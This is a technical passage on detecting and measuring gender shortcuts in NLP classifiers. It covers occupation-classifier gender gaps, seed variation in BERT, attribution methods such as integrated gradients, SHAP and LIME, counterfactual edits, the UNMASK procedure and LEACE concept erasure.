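Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. The logistic regression on words correctly classified 54.5% of them and 71% of the men, so women were only 11.6% of the correctly identified surgeons. In simulations where each round's correct predictions became the next round's candidates, the minority's share shrank with each round. Real recruitment has other sources of candidates, so the simulations probably exaggerate the speed of the decline.

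The cause of the gaps that remain after the deletion is less clear. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained another classifier to guess gender from the shortened biographies, using equal numbers of women and men from each occupation. It was right 68% of the time, so the texts still contained clues to gender. The strongest included "women", "husband" and "mother", which were not on the list of deleted words. Some of the remaining gap may come from these gendered words rather than from stereotypical attributes. Women and men may also have different specialisms within an occupation, in which case the occupation classifier could miss female surgeons because it has seen few examples of the surgery they do.

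The neural network also attended to the word "women" in occupations where the gap was close to zero. Attention is only a rough sign of influence, but the researchers reasonably conclude that a classifier can use gender information without producing a gap.

*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) compares this gap between real women and men with a second gap, calculated by switching only the gender words in each biography. For BERT and another fine-tuned model, the second gap was closer to zero in nearly every occupation. For a few occupations, such as DJ and pastor, the two gaps pointed in opposite directions. The researchers also set the weights of all gender words to zero in a logistic regression. The second gap disappeared, because switching those words could no longer change the predictions, but the first remained in most occupations.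 A small gap after switching gender words is therefore not evidence that a classifier treats real women and men alike.

How one summarises the gaps also matters. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), researchers asked the language model Llama-3.1 to name people's occupations from their biographies. Overall, its true positive rates for women and men differed by only 6 points. The root mean square of the gaps in individual occupations,

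$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{y}\text{Gap}_y^2}$$

was 28.5 points. Gaps in favour of women in some occupations and of men in others presumably cancelled out in the overall figure. The researchers used a reduced version of the dataset, so chance differences in occupations with few biographies may have inflated the second number.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), which covers 16 small open models, also shows that accuracy and gender gaps do not rise and fall together. Qwen2.5-0.5B named the right occupation for 47% of the biographies and SmolLM2-1.7B for 29%, but the more accurate model had twice the gap, 28% against 13%. SmolLM2-360M was worse than SmolLM2-1.7B on both measures, with 14% accuracy and a 24% gap. However, the gap in this study is the difference between the occupations a model predicts for women and those it predicts for men, regardless of their real occupations.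 Even a perfect classifier would have such a gap, because most nurses are women and most surgeons are men.

A model's accuracy can rise while its gender gaps widen, so accuracy alone does not show whether the gaps have changed. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on real biographies, had it complete biographies from their real openings, trained it on the results, and repeated this several times. After four rounds, its accuracy at choosing between two related occupations had risen from 80.1% to 81.9%, but their index of the gender gaps had also risen, from 13.2 to 20.4.

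The increase was not steady, though. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the index rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. The researchers describe the growing bias as silent, which is true of the occupation score but less true of other tests. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 42% to 34% over the same four rounds, but it had hardly changed after the first round, when the gender index was already 15.8.

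### The same training with a different seed

In the news collection, the shortcut was part of the best available rule, so any classifier with a high score was likely to use it. But the data often allow several rules that score equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The model a researcher gets can depend on the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples.

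Researchers pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times per task, producing 100 models for each task. The first task was to score how similar two sentences are. To measure gender associations, the researchers compared a model's score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its score for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They did this for many occupations and correlated the differences with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. A model without gender associations would have a correlation of about zero. The second task was to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The wording of the sentence determines the answer, but a model can also rely on whether "she" fits the occupation.

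| Task | Test score of the 100 models | Correlation with real gender shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pronouns | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

The models' test scores were nearly identical, but some models had much stronger gender associations than others. Test scores and the strength of these associations were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. A researcher could therefore have picked a less stereotypical model with little or no loss of accuracy, but only by measuring the associations separately. Pretraining noticeably influenced the associations, especially in the pronoun task, where fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model tended to resemble each other.

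The MultiBERTs provide a larger sample than five pretrained models. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times, changing only the seed. They trained five pronoun classifiers on top of each model and tested them on template sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was about the same for every seed (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation between the classifiers' gender bias and real employment figures ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

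A difference between two individual models can be mostly luck. For example, Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of training BERT on texts with randomly swapped pronouns, one using them from the start and the other only at the end. The average bias correlation was 0.19 for the first and 0.26 for the second. The difference looked clear when they considered only the variation between seeds ($p = 0.005$), but it was no longer significant when they also allowed for the limited number of occupations in the test ($p = 0.13$).

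These models are old, and artificial sentences may exaggerate how much the seeds matter in practice. But the result is important for measuring how a change in the training texts affects reliance on stereotypical words. If only one classifier is trained on each version of the texts, the seed alone could produce a difference in either direction, so each version needs at least several seeds.

### Whether a better test set would be enough

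One could argue that the problem lies in the test sets. If a test set contained many guides for men that mention makeup and many guides for women that don't, classifier A would fail it, and no other measure would be needed.

A balanced test set can generally show whether a classifier relies on a known shortcut. With 50 texts consistent with the shortcut and 50 inconsistent with it, classifier A would score 50% and classifier B 90%. But the person who builds the test set has to know the shortcut first. Koolen and van Cranenburgh's classifier probably relied on the difference between popular and literary fiction, which a test set balanced for feminine and masculine words would not have revealed. Texts from a different source can expose shortcuts that nobody suspected. RoBERTa, for example, lost about ten points in accuracy between blogs and conversations. Such a loss can indicate a shortcut,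 but it does not identify the feature responsible.

There may also be too few inconsistent texts to measure accuracy on them. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within five points takes roughly 140 texts. If one text in ten is inconsistent, a researcher would need about 1,400 labelled test texts to find that many, which is more than the number of wikiHow guides in the corpus. The researcher could write artificial inconsistent texts instead, but the test would only be as realistic as those texts.

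A single accuracy score is not enough, even on a balanced test set. With 50 stereotype-consistent and 50 inconsistent texts, a classifier that gets 45 of each right has the same accuracy as one that gets 50 and 40 right, although the second probably relies to some extent on stereotypical words. Distinguishing them requires separate scores for the two groups, which is one of the measures the balanced test set was supposed to replace.

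The most important limitation is that a classifier can rely on a word without making any errors because of it. Suppose every guide for men in the test set that mentions makeup also addresses its readers as "guys", and the classifier gives "guys" more weight than "makeup". It then labels all of these guides correctly, so its accuracy on inconsistent texts is perfect. If an editor later deletes "guys", the classifier may label the same guides as written for women. The classifier already relied on "makeup" before the edit, but its accuracy on the original guides could not have revealed this.

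## Measuring reliance by scoring the words of a text

Attribution scores measure each word's contribution to a prediction, so they can reveal reliance on "makeup" even in a guide that the classifier labels correctly.

The scores are easy to calculate for a logistic regression, where each word adds its weight times its count to the log-odds $z$. Suppose "guys" has a weight of 2, "makeup" has a weight of −1.5 and every other term is zero. A guide for men that contains each of these two words once has $z = 0.5$, so the classifier correctly predicts "men". The contribution of −1.5 still shows that the classifier relies on "makeup".

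### Integrated gradients

A fine-tuned language model has no such sum. Its closest equivalent to a weight is a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that multiplying each input by its gradient can give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, although it alone raised the output above 0. The same can happen in a guide that mentions "girls" ten times, because the probability of "women" is then so close to 1 that a slight change to any word makes almost no difference.

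Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that represents the absence of information. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradients on the way. If $F$ is the model's output, the score of input number $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

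Here $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that $x_i$ travels. The scores add up to the total change in output, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

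Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%. They recommend adding up the scores and using more steps if the total does not match the change in output.

A small example can be worked by hand. Let $a$ be 1 if a text contains "girls" and $b$ be 1 if it contains "makeup", and let the probability of "women" be $F(a,b) = \sigma(2a + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The text contains both words and the baseline contains neither. The output rises from $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ to $\sigma(3) \approx 0.953$, which is a change of 0.453. At point $\alpha$ on the line, both inputs equal $\alpha$ and the sum inside $\sigma$ is $3\alpha$. The gradient is therefore $2\sigma'(3\alpha)$ for $a$ and $\sigma'(3\alpha)$ for $b$, and

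$$\int_0^1 \sigma'(3\alpha)\,d\alpha = \frac{\sigma(3) - \sigma(0)}{3} \approx 0.151$$

"Girls" gets 0.302, twice the 0.151 that "makeup" gets. Multiplying the inputs by their gradients at the end of the line would have given only 0.090 and 0.045, because the curve is nearly flat there. The sum with three steps is 0.347, which is much too low, but with 20 steps it is 0.437, about 3% short.

A language model represents each token as a vector of hundreds of numbers, and the token's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers. The baseline may be a vector of zeros or the vector of a special token, such as the mask token, which hides a word during pretraining, or the padding token, which fills unused space.

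Completeness is one of several conditions that Sundararajan and colleagues use to justify the method. Such conditions exclude some bad methods, but they do not guarantee sensible scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes a method that meets four of the conditions by following a path that doubles back. For the function $x_1x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), it assigns scores of 1 and −1, even though the output and $x_2$ are the same at both points.

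### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME are the best-known alternatives to integrated gradients. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the words are added to the baseline one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the example above, "girls" adds 0.381 if it comes first and 0.222 if it comes second, so its score is 0.301, almost the same as with integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes integrated gradients as the continuous counterpart of this procedure. But the two methods can disagree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.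 LIME repeatedly removes random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. The weights of the linear model are the words' scores. LIME and the basic form of SHAP need only the classifier's outputs, but they may need thousands of them for a long text.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) identifies general weaknesses in both gradient-based and word-removal methods. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which may not match the effect of removing a whole word. Removing words tests the model on incomplete texts unlike those in its training data. Integrated gradients also has this second problem, since a point halfway between a baseline and a real text does not correspond to any text.

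### Tests on planted shortcuts

The choice of method can change which words seem important. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four methods on a film review, all explaining the same prediction by the same BERT classifier. One method gives the token "eastwood" the highest score in the review, two give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling score. Someone who suspected the classifier of relying on actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

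To find out which methods to trust, the researchers planted shortcuts in three collections: short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented tokens that did not occur in the original data, inserted them into copies of existing texts, and labelled the copies according to the tokens. These copies made each collection 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the token counted only if a second one was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

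The researchers then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On new texts where only the planted tokens determined the label, every one of these classifiers was right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points. The planted tokens must therefore have been the most important ones in the new texts, so a good method should rank them at the top. For BERT on the long film reviews, the table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first, or in the top two if there were two.

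| Method | Single token | Token that needs a second one | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, hidden-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, filler-token baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

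The crudest method, which takes the gradient for each token and measures the length of that vector, did best. Averaging the numbers in the vector instead lowered the shares to between 0.34 and 0.41, probably because positive and negative numbers cancelled out. The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With the hidden-word baseline, the method did worse when used to explain the probability rather than the log-odds. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

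No method was best for every model. For an LSTM on the same reviews, integrated gradients with a zero baseline found 80% of the tokens whose order mattered, while the length of the gradient found only 52%. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient's length for BERT, but it is always positive, so it cannot show whether a word points to women or to men. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

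A planted token that always determines the label is a much stronger clue than "pink". In 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues ran a harder test, using actors' names that they had planted in a small share of film reviews. They scored the "bad" name and a random name in 1,000 positive reviews and measured how well the scores separated the two. LIME and their own method, which is based on attention heads, both did better than integrated gradients at every frequency of planting. Their method needs only one run of the model per text, compared with 3,000 for LIME. However, if a model uses the whole sentence, the information may have accumulated at the final full stop, which the method could then wrongly single out.

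Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, tested attribution on gender classification itself. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic novels and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Uncle". Only the gendered words differ, so no other word predicts the label. The researchers measured the share of the total score that fell on those words. With $s_j$ as the share of the score on word $j$, and $h_j$ equal to 1 for gendered words and 0 for others,

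$$\text{mass accuracy} = \sum_j s_j h_j$$

Integrated gradients did best on BERT, with LIME and a gradient-based form of SHAP close behind. But when only the words for the subject of the sentence changed, most methods assigned those words less than a quarter of the score.

The scores may still have been accurate. The test counts words as correct if they predict the label in the data, but BERT may have used other words because of associations from pretraining. If it relied on "kitchen" to recognise a woman, a high score for "kitchen" would be accurate, but the test would count it as an error. Wilming and colleagues found higher mass accuracy for a small network without pretraining, which fits this explanation, though a simpler network may also be easier to explain. The planted tokens of Bastings and colleagues are better evidence about the scoring methods, because separate checks showed that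 the classifiers used those tokens.

The results in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) are not encouraging either. The test uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one small edit, and scores a model's internal features rather than the words of the text. The measure is the chance that a feature affected by the edit ranks above one picked at random, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SHAP and integrated gradients both scored 0.79 when the edit inserted a word, but 0.52 and 0.51 when it removed one.

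Developers can also tamper with the scores. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) mentions studies in which LIME and SHAP exposed a model's reliance on gendered words, but also others that deliberately trained models so that such words received low scores while the predictions stayed biased. A company under investigation might have a reason to do this, though nobody does with wikiHow guides. So while a high score for "makeup" is a good reason to suspect that a model relies on the word, a low score is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

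### From single texts to a word list

Researchers describe a whole class by combining the scores from many texts into a ranked list. Fanton and Roth calculated every score with respect to the label "women", so positive scores point to women and negative scores to men. Each step in turning these scores into the published lists, such as averaging them or leaving out word fragments, can change the result.

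The baseline matters even if the method is otherwise sound, because completeness makes a text's scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for the baseline. Suppose a classifier assigns "women" a probability of 0.83 at the baseline. If it assigns "women" a probability of 1 for a guide for women and 0 for a guide for men, the scores add up to 0.17 in the first guide and −0.83 in the second. If the baseline probability were 0.5, the totals would be 0.5 and −0.5. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 wikiHow study reports its baseline, which is unfortunate because the baseline had a large effect on BERT's results on the planted tokens.

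A word's average score depends on whether guides that do not contain the word are counted. In a set of 1,000 guides, for example, a rare word might score 0.5 in two guides and a common word 0.05 in 200. When averaged over only the guides that contain it, the rare word scores ten times as high as the common one. When averaged over all the guides, the rare word scores 0.001 and the common word 0.01. Leaving out the guides without the word can put a word at the top of the list because of chance results in two guides, but including them can give a low rank to a rare word that is decisive wherever it occurs.

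Fanton and Roth's description fits either average, but scores as low as 0.001 for "nerd" suggest that they counted all the guides. If so, words from guides for men have low averages partly because there are few such guides. The top word for women in English scores 3.6 times as high as the top word for men. In Italian, where the two classes are closer in size, the ratio is only about 2. Comparing words within one list is therefore safer than comparing them between the two lists.

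Some tokens are only parts of words. Fanton and Roth's full list for men includes "ologne", evidently the end of "cologne". Leaving out such fragments removes "cologne" from the results, though it is the sort of word the researchers were looking for. Wilming and colleagues avoid this by adding up the scores of a word's fragments. Eshuijs and colleagues compared this sum with the highest fragment score and found little difference.

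The lists also separate capitalized and lowercase forms of a word. In the English list, "girl", "girls", "Girl" and "Girls" take up four of the first twelve places. A model that ignores capitals can fit more distinct words in its top 20, so a stereotypical word can appear there without being any more influential.

Some of the largest scores belong to tokens that are not part of the text. In Fanton and Roth's classifier of guides for kids and teenagers, the marker that ends every text scored −0.579, while "teen", the strongest word for teenagers, scored −0.010. The marker is identical in every text, so it cannot itself be a clue to the audience. Omitting it makes the list of scores readable but leaves out the largest one.

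Cutting texts off at 512 tokens causes a different problem. A list based on the shortened guides correctly omits words that the classifier never received, but it is an incomplete description of the guides because it misses whatever writers tend to put near the end. A word can also drop out of the list if an editor adds a long introduction that pushes it past the cutoff.

Finally, the comparison can depend on where the list is cut off. Fanton and colleagues compared the top 20 tokens in 2025. In the 2024 list for women, counting punctuation and the end marker, "pink" is 20th with a score of 0.015242 and "skirts" is 21st with 0.015235. "Nerd" is 20th for men. A cut-off at 19 would have removed both "pink" and "nerd", and a different random seed could probably do the same. Comparing scores over several seeds would be more informative than comparing which tokens are in the top 20.

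### Who decides which words are stereotypical

An attribution score does not show whether a word is stereotypical. In 2025, Fanton and colleagues marked the stereotypical words in their lists themselves, which they call "a subjective qualitative analysis by the authors". Few people would dispute "lipstick", but reasonable people could disagree about "hair", "skin", "jeans" and "friends", which are also in the lists. Someone who knows which classifier a list comes from may also unintentionally judge the borderline words differently.

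The study treats "gentleman" as a stereotypical word when it compares the lists, but its appendix includes it in a fixed list of 36 group terms for a simple comparison classifier. Either choice is defensible, since the word both names a man and describes an ideal of how men should behave. But in lists of 20 words, moving one word to the other category can noticeably change the result.

A fixed lexicon would remove most of this freedom. Researchers would collect candidate words before calculating any scores, then have several people rate how strongly each word is associated with women or men, without telling them where the words came from. They would report how far the raters agree and exclude the words they disagree on. Fanton and colleagues did something similar for whole passages, paying 21 raters £6 each for every set of 50. If a word takes no longer to rate than a passage, 200 words would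 cost about £500.

With such a lexicon $L$, one could calculate the share of the total score that falls on stereotypical words in each guide, ignoring signs:

$$\text{stereotype share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in L} |s_j|}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of word $j$ before any rescaling. This measure needs no cut-off and counts many weak words as well as a few strong ones. Any errors in the scores would still affect it, so it makes sense to calculate it with more than one attribution method.

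Fixed lists have worked well for gendered terms. *Gender-neutral language detection in instructional texts* (2023) compares five classifiers on revisions of wikiHow guides, and the best one looked up words in a fixed list. Stereotypical words are harder to list because there are many more of them and people's associations change. For ambiguous words such as "dress", raters would need to see the word in a sentence, and the program would have to tell its uses apart.

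## Measuring and removing reliance by changing the input or the model

A researcher can test whether a classifier relies on "makeup" by deleting the word from a guide and comparing the classifier's outputs before and after. A trained classifier always gives the same output for the same text, so any difference must come from the edit. Attribution scores support a weaker claim, because integrated gradients relies mostly on points that are not real texts, and SHAP and LIME combine results from many versions of the text in which other words are missing too.

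Word counts cannot replace the edit either, because the classifier may be using a word like "skirt" that often occurs alongside "makeup".

### Masking, deletion and counterfactual edits

Masking replaces a word with the mask token, while deletion removes the word without leaving a placeholder. A counterfactual edit changes one aspect of a text but keeps the rest and the correct label the same, for example by replacing "makeup" with "sunscreen".

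To measure reliance, one makes the same kind of edit in many texts and averages the change in output. If $x_i$ is a text, $x'_i$ its edited version and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the classifier assigns to class $y$, then

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(y \mid x'_i) - p(y \mid x_i)\big]$$

The result depends on the texts as well as on the classifier. In the earlier logistic regression, "guys" has a weight of 2 and "makeup" a weight of −1.5. In a guide for men that contains each word once, deleting "makeup" raises the probability of "men" from 0.62 to 0.88. In a guide that contains "guys" four times, the same deletion raises it only from 0.9985 to 0.9997, although the log-odds rise by 1.5 in both guides. Comparisons between two classifiers should therefore use the same edited texts, and it makes sense to report the change in log-odds as well.

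Positive and negative changes can also cancel out, so it is useful to average the absolute changes too. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, did both for classifiers that rate film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They made a female and a male version of each test review by swapping words such as "she" and "he", and compared the two ratings. For one classifier, the average difference was only 0.0002, but the average absolute difference was 0.0093. The gender words affected this classifier's ratings, raising some and lowering others.

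Of their 63 classifiers, 41 significantly favoured the male versions and 16 the female ones. But the differences were small. The largest average absolute difference was 0.017, and with 25,000 test reviews even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Swapping words from a list of 341 pairs nearly always produced larger differences than swapping only five pairs of pronouns.

### Edits that change more than the cue

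The edit must have caused the change in output, but it may have done more than remove the cue. Deleting "makeup" from "put on your makeup before the party" leaves a broken sentence, and replacing it with a mask token adds a token that never appears in the fine-tuning texts. The output may therefore change because the text is odd rather than because the word is missing. A simple control is to mask other words of similar frequency and check whether the output changes as much.

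An edit can also change the correct label. If someone replaces "girls" with "guys" throughout a wikiHow guide, the guide now addresses men, so a classifier that predicts the audience should change its answer. Swapping group terms therefore tests whether an audience classifier responds to legitimate evidence, while replacing stereotypical attributes tests whether it relies on shortcuts.

A replacement word has associations of its own. Replacing "makeup" with "cologne" removes a feminine word and adds a masculine one, so the change in output combines both effects. Replacing "makeup" with "lipstick" might not change the output, even if the classifier relies heavily on words for cosmetics.

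Finally, cues can be redundant. If a guide contains both "makeup" and "skirt", and either is enough for the classifier to predict "women" with near certainty, deleting just one will hardly change the output. Only deleting both will reveal the reliance, but not how much each word contributed.

### Recommendation letters without gendered words

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove gender from 8,992 recommendation letters for applicants to an American training programme for anaesthetists. They replaced the applicants' names with placeholders and all other explicitly gendered words with their female counterparts. Then they fine-tuned DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Meta's Llama 2 to predict the applicant's gender.

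Next, they looked for words that still revealed the applicant's gender, using SHAP and, separately, a measure of how distinctive each word is of the letters for women or for men. With each method, they picked the ten most revealing nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives for each gender. They then masked these words (up to 60 per method) and retrained the models. The last row of the table gives the scores of a program that always outputs "male".

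| Version of the letters | DistilBERT, accuracy | DistilBERT, macro F1 | Llama 2, accuracy | Llama 2, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only names replaced | 99.9% | 0.999 | not tested | not tested |
| Gendered words neutralised | 63.3% | 0.577 | 61.2% | 0.561 |
| Words chosen by SHAP masked too | 59.7% | 0.550 | 69.0% | 0.408 |
| Words chosen by distinctiveness masked too | 61.0% | 0.563 | 68.5% | 0.407 |
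| Always "male" | 69.0% | 0.408 | 69.0% | 0.408 |

Men are the subject of 69% of the letters, so a program that always guessed a man would be 69% accurate. Alexander and colleagues describe 63% as well above chance and note that 60% still exceeds random guessing, but both figures are below that baseline and exceed chance only if chance means 50%.

DistilBERT did have some information about gender, however. With the gendered words neutralised, it correctly identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57%. Random guessing averages 50%, however often the guess is "woman". After the SHAP words were masked, DistilBERT's average was 56%. The test set contained only about 280 letters for women, so each of these averages has a standard error of nearly two points. DistilBERT therefore probably did do slightly better than random guessing, but the one-point drop after masking may be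 due to chance.

After masking, Llama 2's scores are almost exactly those of the program that always answers "male", which means it had more or less stopped distinguishing between the letters. A failed training run could have the same result, so Llama 2's apparently much larger loss is poor evidence that the masked words were important.

Masking a few dozen words hardly changed DistilBERT's average, which should have fallen close to 50% if those words had carried most of the signal. The remaining clues must therefore be spread over many other words. Some of them are probably topics, since a classifier given only a list of which of 251 topics occurred in a letter reached a macro F1 of 0.55, the same as DistilBERT after the masking. The placeholders may also have been clues, because the one for identifying details was among the most distinctive terms in the letters for women.

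Because the researchers retrained the models, the experiment measures how much information about gender remains in the letters, not how much the original classifier relied on the masked words. A retrained classifier can use cues that the original one did not use, so measuring reliance requires keeping the classifier fixed.

In a small test closer to this, the researchers took letters that DistilBERT had classified correctly before the masking but incorrectly after it, masked one word at a time, and counted how often the prediction changed. They published results for ten of the distinctive words, and for six of these the direction of the changes matched the word's use in the letters. The four exceptions included "research" and "leadership", which were more distinctive of the letters for women, although masking them changed more predictions from male to female than the reverse. The counts may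 not hold for other letters, because the researchers chose these ones for their changed predictions, but they are a reason not to infer how a classifier uses a word from the word's frequency.

The masking also leaves incomplete sentences in the letters, which the researchers consider acceptable only if a machine evaluates the letters. It also hides words like "research" and "leadership", which an admissions committee would presumably want to read.

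### Finding shortcuts automatically with UNMASK

Alexander and colleagues chose their words from what the classifiers and the data had already revealed about gender. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, propose a more general procedure, which finds candidate shortcuts of any kind and then uses edits to check whether a classifier depends on them. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for certain words.
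2. Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, checks the code, and a program removes duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go together with one label more often than expected. They have to pass again on texts held back for this purpose, and the ten with the best scores go on to the next step.
4. The researchers look at texts where the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. If the classifier predicts the pattern's usual label unusually often there, it may rely on the pattern.
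5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the new text's label without knowing the old one. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average probability of the associated label falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

The researchers first applied this to MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI ("follows", "contradicts" or neither). GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Of the final ten, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The patterns included well-known shortcuts. For example, removing words that the two sentences shared lowered BERT's probability of "follows" by up to 15 points, and removing negations from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 8 points.

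The pattern most strongly correlated with a label, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee reliance. Their figures for this pattern are not very convincing, because removing it lowered the probability by 7 points on average, about as much as removing some confirmed patterns did. With only 27 edited pairs, the test could easily have missed a real effect. A better example is the pattern with a word like "there" or "is" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second. BERT relied on it, but RoBERTa's output hardly changed in 78 edited pairs.

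They also tested classifiers of toxic online comments, which tend to treat any mention of certain groups as a sign of toxicity. Without using labels for these groups, the procedure found patterns that covered six of the eight groups annotated in the data, such as Muslims and Black people. Simple word statistics did worse, since their ten strongest words were all insults. But the procedure missed the other two groups, "male" and "female", so for work on gender, a procedure like this should supplement a list of known gendered words rather than replace it.

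Removing the patterns lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. GPT-4o usually removed several patterns at once, so these figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect. The largest drop came from removing insults such as "idiot", but it is doubtful that these are a shortcut, because insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. A reviewer checked 100 of the edits from both tasks and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

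For film reviews, the procedure found many patterns such as "terrible" or "superb", but removing them changed BERT's output by less than one point on average. The researchers expected this, since such words express the opinion that the label records. But the edits had to preserve that opinion, presumably by expressing it in other words. The result therefore shows that BERT did not depend on those exact words, but it does not show that BERT could classify reviews without any words of praise or blame. The same limit would apply to edits that replace one feminine word with another.

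UNMASK can only find patterns that fit into a line of code, so it would miss shortcuts based on topic or style, such as the one Koolen and van Cranenburgh's classifier of Dutch novels probably used.

### Erasing gender from a model's vectors

One can also leave the text unchanged and edit the vectors that the model computes from it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) starts from the result that a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, can learn nothing about gender from a set of vectors if and only if the average vector for women equals the average vector for men. This is because a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector.

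LEACE makes the two averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes the direction in which the two averages differ, and finally reverses the rescaling. For a vector $x$,

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors, $W$ does the rescaling, $W^{+}$ reverses it, and $P$ keeps only the part of a vector along the direction to be removed.

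The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one number in the vectors is 0 for every woman, −1 for half of the men and 1 for the other half. Its average is 0 for both women and men, so a logistic regression gives it a weight of zero. A small neural network could still learn that any value other than 0 means a man.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method using a logistic regression that predicts occupation from BERT's vectors for De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies. The gender gap in the table is again the root mean square over all occupations.

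| Classifier | Occupation accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, classifier fitted again | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. But when the researchers retrained the occupation classifier on the erased vectors, most of the gap came back. The new classifier was evidently using other differences between women and men. One possible reason is that the average vectors for women and men can be equal over all biographies but still differ among surgeons. Measuring the gap only right after erasure would therefore give too optimistic a result for any system that is later trained further.

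More recent work has focused on nonlinear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applied LEACE to vectors representing face photographs. Linear classifiers then did no better than guessing on the data used for the erasure, but a small neural network could still recover the erased attribute. The paper's main measure of leakage stayed between 0.86 and 0.90, where 0.5 means guessing.

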